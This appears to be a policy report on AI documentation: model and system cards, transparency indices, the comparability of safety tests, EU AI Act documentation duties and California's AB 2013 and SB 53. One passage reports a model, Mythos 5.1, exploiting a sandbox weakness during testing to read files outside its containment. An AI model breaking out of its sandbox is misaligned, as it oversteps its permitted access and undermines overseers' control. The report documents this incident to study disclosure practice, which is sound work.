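OpenAI's description of its training data became shorter between July and September 2026. The GPT-5.6 description was 96 words long, named three kinds of source (the public internet, partners, and material from users and trainers), and described the company's filters. The GPT-6 Astra description was 23 words long and described the datasets only as "diverse", but the Astra card also added a new set of alignment tests and a chapter on internal use.

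Google has made some effort to disclose more. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind announced that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones, particularly about the training dataset. But later cards in the series can be brief on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information on training data processing.

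Developers probably withhold their data sources for commercial and legal reasons, since a list might help competitors or attract lawsuits. As a result, the cards give the least detail about training data, where outsiders depend on them most, because anyone with access to a model can test its behavior but only the developer knows what it was trained on.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows the same imbalance across the industry. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score was 40 out of 100 (41 on the project's website), down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data, computing power and the effects of models after release were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

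Part of the fall from 58 to 40 may come from stricter questions and a different group of companies, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The fall therefore does not mean that companies withdrew a third of their information. The ranking of topics within 2025 does not have this problem because it does not compare different years.

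The indicators also require specific details. For one of them, a company must disclose the five largest sources, by volume, of data from people's use of its own products. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a 0 on this indicator. Another requires the name of the company's web crawler and a way for website owners to opt out, the kind of detail Anthropic gives about its own crawler.

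### Can readers compare the results?

Even within the same card, two tests can show opposite changes. In OpenAI's test on difficult conversations about sexual content, 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers broke the rules, compared with 5.6% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI also replayed a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the new model and, from the results, predicted that the share of answers with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

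The new model therefore looks slightly better on the first measure and worse on the second. Both results can be correct, because the first set contains cases that were hard for earlier models and the second reflects ordinary use. But someone who compared the 5.2% with a rival's 0.07% would conclude that one company's model was over 70 times worse, even though both figures might come from the same model.

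Scores are also hard to compare over time. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its tests of hate and harassment and renamed "violence" as "gore". OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores across cards unless they appear in the same table. It had also changed its simulation method since the previous card, so it could not properly check whether its earlier forecasts had come true. For Astra, the company dropped two older tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads) because recent models scored too well on them for the results to be informative.

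Each of these changes is reasonable, since a test that every model passes is useless. But together they make it hard to tell whether models are becoming safer, except from the comparisons that the developer chooses to publish. Evaluation Cards, a proposal from June 2026, applies the card format to evaluations. For a jailbreak test, a useful record would include the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts per attack and the scoring method. Two companies could then at least see where their tests differ.

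*Blueprints of Trust* proposes a Hazard-Aware System Card that covers changes after release. The card would include a running record of safety and security flaws, each with a permanent identifier. Software companies already use CVE numbers to identify security vulnerabilities, so a customer can check whether a supplier has fixed a particular one. The proposal adds a similar number for safety hazards.

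Frontier developers already report such flaws, but in running text. During external testing, for example, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Because the incident has no identifier to look up, a customer checking whether Anthropic had fixed the weakness by the next version would have to search the next card for a matching description.

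Shared identifiers would work less well for model behaviour than for software bugs. A programmer can usually confirm that a patch removes a bug, but a model that no longer fails on one prompt may still fail on a slightly different one, so marking a problem "fixed" would often mean only that the developer could not reproduce it.

### The case for short cards

Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to fit on one or two pages. At two minutes a page, the card for Fable 5.1 takes about seven hours to read, and new cards appear every few weeks. The table's four Claude cards from February to September 2026 total 975 pages. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, now concentrates on what is new in each.

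Long cards are also harder to keep correct. OpenAI revised the health results for GPT-6 Astra 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. It published the correction in a dated list, which helps readers who know to look for it, but someone who saved the first edition would still have the wrong figures.

A short document with the main findings is enough for most readers, and the companies have begun to provide one. Anthropic's summary is four pages long, and OpenAI published a separate safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that links to the full card. A hospital choosing a chatbot could start there and then read only the chapter on health. A researcher who wants to check a claim about biological weapons still needs the details of each test.

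Short cards also suit small updates. Google's list has 28 entries for Gemini models, 16 of them published or updated in 2026, and repeating everything in each would waste the reader's time. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash refers readers to its predecessor's card for hardware, software and data processing. This works as long as the older card remains online and still applies.

But a card can also be short because the developer has left things out. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and for at least a week its spokesperson told Fortune that one was "forthcoming". People used the model for weeks before Google published any account of its risks. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the published report "meager" and "worrisome".

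## Documentation required by law, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, specifies what documents about data, models, systems and use must contain. Because the same lawmakers drafted the requirements for every level, the Act is a fairer test of whether breadth grows with scope than templates written by unrelated researchers. It applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Under the Act, a provider develops AI and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally. The company behind the skin tool would be a provider, and each clinic would be a deployer.

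### The public summary of training data

The Act requires a separate document about data only for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their own products. Providers of these models must publish a summary of the training data using the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The template has 12 numbered parts and about 42 required fields. Fourteen of these fields cover the provider, the model, the data as a whole, copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The other 28 depend on where the data came from.

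| Source of the data | Required fields | Most specific information |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 4 | Name and link for each large dataset |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | 2 | Kind of content, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | 4 | Names, if already publicly known |
| Web pages the provider crawled | 8 | List of the main domain names |
| The provider's own users | 4 | Products that supplied the data |
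| Output of other AI models | 4 | Names of the models |
| Anything else | 2 | A description |

Each source has a conditional section that opens with one or two yes/no questions. A provider that trained only on public datasets would fill in about 25 of the 42 fields.

The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains why the required detail is uneven. A publisher that licensed its archive to an AI company already knows about the deal, so providers have to disclose little about licensed data. A newspaper whose website the company crawled may have no way to find out except through the public summary, so providers have to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company and a small one each crawled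 2 million domains, the large company would list 200,000 and the small one 1,000.

Other fields on the form require very little. Providers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. They don't have to disclose what share of the data came from each source, so a provider could comply with less detail than Meta gave in its card for LLaMA. No field covers whether people in the data consented to its use. The Commission's AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular book or song.

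### Two lists and one form for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must also write technical documentation for the authorities. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists 11 items required for every such model. Six make up a general description of the model, including its tasks, architecture and licence. The other five cover its development: integration into products, design and training, data, computing power used and energy consumed.

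The European Commission's copy of *Annex XII* has a separate list, also of 11 items, for downstream developers, the companies that build the model into their own products. It covers compatible software and the maximum input size, but not energy or computing power.

Oliver and Bommasani chaired the group that turned both lists into a practical form. Their chapter is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can voluntarily sign to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories must record all the information the form lists, but they may use another format. They must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. A company that becomes a provider by adapting someone else's model has to document only its own changes.

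The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has 36 named fields, each marked with its intended readers. The AI Office and national authorities can each request 33 of them, and downstream developers receive 20. Only downstream developers receive the three fields on the hardware, software and other technical means needed to use the model.

Depth varies by reader too, even within a single field:

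| Topic | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | – |
| Training time | In days | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | – |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Full description | Full description | – |
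| How the provider cleaned and processed data | Full description | Full description | Full description |

Fifteen fields have recommended lengths, which total about 3,000 words, including 1,400 about data. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has only 23 words on training data. But the provider doesn't have to publish any of this documentation, and the authorities may request only the items they strictly need for a stated purpose. A frontier developer could therefore meet its documentation duties in full while publishing almost nothing about data in its system card.

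### High-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes most systems as posing little or no risk. High-risk systems include those that score exams, sort job applications or decide who gets a loan, and those used as safety components in products such as surgical robots. The skin tool would probably be high-risk too, as a medical device.

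Only high-risk systems need the full technical documentation listed in the European Commission's copy of *Annex IV*. The list has nine points. The first two, a general description and an account of development, have eight lettered items each, which makes 23 items at the lowest level. The remaining points are:

- how the system works and how people monitor and control it, including its accuracy for particular groups
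- why the chosen performance measures are appropriate
- the system for managing risks
- changes during the system's life
- the technical standards applied
- the EU declaration of conformity
- the plan for monitoring performance after sale

Annex IV takes several ideas from the research templates. One item is "datasheets" describing the training data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning. The accuracy requirement amounts to disaggregated evaluation, so the skin tool's maker would have to report that the tool catches 70% of melanomas on dark skin and 95% on light skin. The file also includes a declaration of conformity, the kind of document IBM's researchers modelled FactSheets on.

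The 23 items vary widely in how much documentation they require. One is the software version, while another is a detailed description of the whole risk management system, which could fill a binder. Some items also overlap. Two consecutive ones include a basic description of the user interface, and human oversight appears under both the second and third points.

### Instructions and notices for use

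Clinics would receive a different document, the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists six points for these instructions, one of which has seven sub-items, making 12 items at the lowest level. They include the intended purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable misuse, human oversight and maintenance. Results for particular groups are required only "when appropriate". They would clearly be appropriate for a skin tool, since a clinic with many dark-skinned patients needs to know how often the tool misses their melanomas.

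The provider writes these instructions before anyone has used the system in that clinic. The Act less often requires the deployer to write its own account. *Obligations on deployers*, a 2024 guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They describe how they intend to use it, for how long and on whom, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. This assessment is the closest the Act comes to a usage card, although it covers planned rather than actual use.

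For many everyday uses, the only duty is to tell people that AI is involved. For instance, a chatbot's provider must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and someone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A short notice is enough because its reader has a much simpler decision to make than a clinic or a regulator does.

### Does the count rise with scope?

| Document | Level | Main points | Items or fields |
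|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Data | 12 | 42 |
| Model Documentation Form | Model | – | 36 |
| Annex XI, all general-purpose models | Model | 2 | 11 |
| Annex XI, models with systemic risk | Model | 5 | 14 |
| Annex XII | Model | 2 | 11 |
| Annex IV | System | 9 | 23 |
| Instructions for use | Use | 6 | 12 |

The first two documents are forms and the others are lists in the law. Forms divide subjects more finely than lists do, so the counts can be compared fairly only within each type. The items in Annexes XI and XII, for example, became 36 fields when they were made into a form. The form for models has slightly fewer fields than the form for data. The lists double in length from models to high-risk systems, then shrink by about half for use.

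So the Act supports the claim that documentation broadens with scope in the step from models to systems, but not in the step from data to models. The number of prompts in datasheets, model cards and FactSheets follows the same pattern.

Even for systems, counts of the required information differ. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier analyses of what the draft Act required in technical documentation. One identified 20 pieces of information for systems and their datasets, and the other found 50 in Annex IV alone.

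### Risk matters more than level

The skin tool and a service that sorts holiday photographs are both systems, but the skin tool needs all 23 items in Annex IV plus the instructions for use, while the photograph service needs no technical documentation under Annex IV. This difference is larger than the one between any two neighbouring levels in the table.

Riskier models also require more documentation. A few of the most advanced general-purpose models count as having systemic risk, meaning that their failures could affect public health, safety or society across the EU. For these models, Annex XI requires providers to describe three more things: how they evaluated the model, how they tested it against deliberate attacks, and how the software components fit together. The third describes a system, although the document is about a model.

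The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation in Annexes XI and XII if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its use. They still have to publish the summary of training data. That summary is then the broadest document the Act requires of them, although data documentation is usually the narrowest level. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

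Company size affects the depth of the documentation more than its breadth. Small firms and, since 2026, somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps may provide the elements of Annex IV "in a simplified manner", according to the European Commission's *Article 11*, but all nine points still apply. The Commission must produce a form for this, which the bodies that certify products must accept. The work this saves will depend on how short an answer the form allows for items such as the risk management system.

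Other laws can also reduce the work. Makers of regulated products such as medical devices already write technical files, and Article 11 lets them combine those files with the AI documentation into a single set. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes a new provision that may reduce some duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties.

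The authorities could see the skin tool's full file and the clinics would have its instructions, but neither document is written for patients. Someone whose melanoma the tool missed would depend on the clinic or a regulator to learn that the 70% figure existed.

### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but those for high-risk systems do not. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

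| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Training-data summary and documentation for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models; most duties to tell people about AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Technical documentation and instructions for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
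| 2 August 2028 | The same for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for regulated products. If the skin tool is a medical device, its provider has until August 2028 to comply.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of the most advanced models, examine the models, order them off the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It describes these powers in an official answer on its enforcement of the AI Act. It plans to keep settling most questions in technical discussions with providers and to use the powers when those discussions fail.

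Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The designers of FactSheets had also faced a lack of standards.

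The missing standards may not settle what belongs in the documentation either. Golpayegani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies did not include standards for documenting data, models or systems. Without such a standard, one honest company could write two pages for a point of Annex IV and another could write fifty for the same point.

### California's two laws

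California also regulates data and models separately. AB 2013 covers the training data of generative AI, and SB 53 covers frontier models. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Document | Summary of the training data | Report on each new or substantially changed frontier model |
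| Items | 12 | 7, plus 4 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Examples | Sources or owners, number of data points, copyright, personal information, dates of collection | Release date, languages, intended uses; for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators |

In California, too, the list of required items is longer for data than for models, and larger developers must document more. But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of the data. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range, and several items are little more than yes/no questions, such as whether the datasets include personal information. Unlike the EU, AB 2013 doesn't require a list of crawled domains.

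SB 53 requires no information about training data. Its seven basic items would fit on half a page, and most of the substantive information comes from the four items for large developers. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 explicitly allows developers to include the required information in a system card or model card. The long cards that frontier developers already published can therefore serve as the legal report, so the law mainly makes it harder for them to stop publishing these cards.

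At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. The EU's summary could also expose trade secrets, so the Commission left out the exact mix of sources, which competitors would probably find most useful.

### The dispute over the burden

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Outside verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between €9,000 and €14,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's value. These estimates cover all the requirements, not just documentation.

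The average understates the burden on cheap products, because much of the work in Annex IV depends on what a system does, not on its price. If compliance cost the same €9,000 for a tool worth €20,000, it would equal 45% of the tool's value. A start-up with one product also can't reuse its procedures and staff for the next product, as a large company can. These disadvantages are the best argument for lighter documentation requirements for smaller firms.

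Another objection, besides the cost for small firms, is that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, as the legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mostly bought the EU time. This is largely right about documentation, because the delay doesn't shorten the nine points of Annex IV, which will still apply in December 2027.

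Others think the changes went too far. In *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the EU research project ALFIE, the policy scholar Philip Haynes writes that some civil society groups saw them as a retreat from consumer and human rights. He also reports that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that regulation was holding back industrial AI.

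One argument for keeping the duties is that authors often leave out limitations and risks where documentation is voluntary, as it is on Hugging Face. An employer buying software to sort job applications is unlikely to discover such a gap alone, and a rejected applicant is even less likely to. Annex IV requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. If the software turns out to reject older applicants unfairly, an investigator can use these reports to establish whether the provider tested for this before the sale and what it found. They would be much stronger evidence than a report written after a complaint.

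Downstream developers also depend on the model provider's documentation. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to document the whole system, including parts it did not make. If the large provider withholds information, the small firm can't complete its own documentation. Cutting the provider's duties could therefore create more work for the companies that simplification is meant to help.

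Neither side has results to cite yet, because no provider has had to comply with the high-risk duties. It will remain uncertain until at least 2028 whether Annex IV leads to safer systems or mainly to unread documents. The cost estimate is also untested, because it is a forecast made before the final text existed.

### AI Cards as a summary of the file

A full technical file is too long for most readers and may contain trade secrets. Golpayegani and colleagues, one of whom, Hupont, also worked on use case cards, therefore designed a visual summary of it, the AI Card, with nine sections:

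| Section | Content |
|---|---|
| General information | Version, provider, main techniques |
| Intended use | Field, purpose, ability used, deployer, people affected |
| Key components | Models, datasets and other software, with links to their documents |
| Data processing | Whether the system uses personal, anonymised or licensed data |
| Human involvement | Who knows about the system and who can challenge or reverse its output |
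| Risk profile | Likelihood and severity of harms, and types of safeguard |
| Quality | A chart of accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and similar properties |
| Planned changes | What will change, how often and with what effect |
| Rules and certificates | Laws, standards and codes that the system follows |

The card is short because it leaves details of data and models to datasheets and model cards. Besides the visual card, there is a machine-readable version that can hold more detail. An authority could use this version to search many systems at once, for example to find those with no safeguard against discrimination.

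The worked example is Proctify, an invented program that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts a supervisor to suspicious behaviour. It may be less accurate for students with darker skin, raise more false alarms for those who wear glasses, and make more errors for those whose disability affects their facial movements. The visual card shows ratings for such risks and the types of safeguard, but not details such as how often glasses trigger a false alarm.

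Twenty-three master's students in data protection and AI law rated the design after a presentation about it. They gave it 66.3 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey, slightly below the usual benchmark of 68 for an average product. They found the parts well integrated (4.2 out of 5) and fairly easy to use (4.0), but tended to agree that people would need technical support (3.4) and that they had a lot to learn first (3.3).

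The students also wanted a key to the abbreviations, details of tests and known bugs, and the system's limitations. Annex IV explicitly covers limitations in performance, but the summary left them out, even though they are among the things a buyer most needs to know. All the students thought the card had some use for communication between developers and authorities, but four did not consider it valuable for informing the public. The survey measured opinions, not whether readers could find and understand a particular fact. People without legal training would probably have found the card harder to understand.
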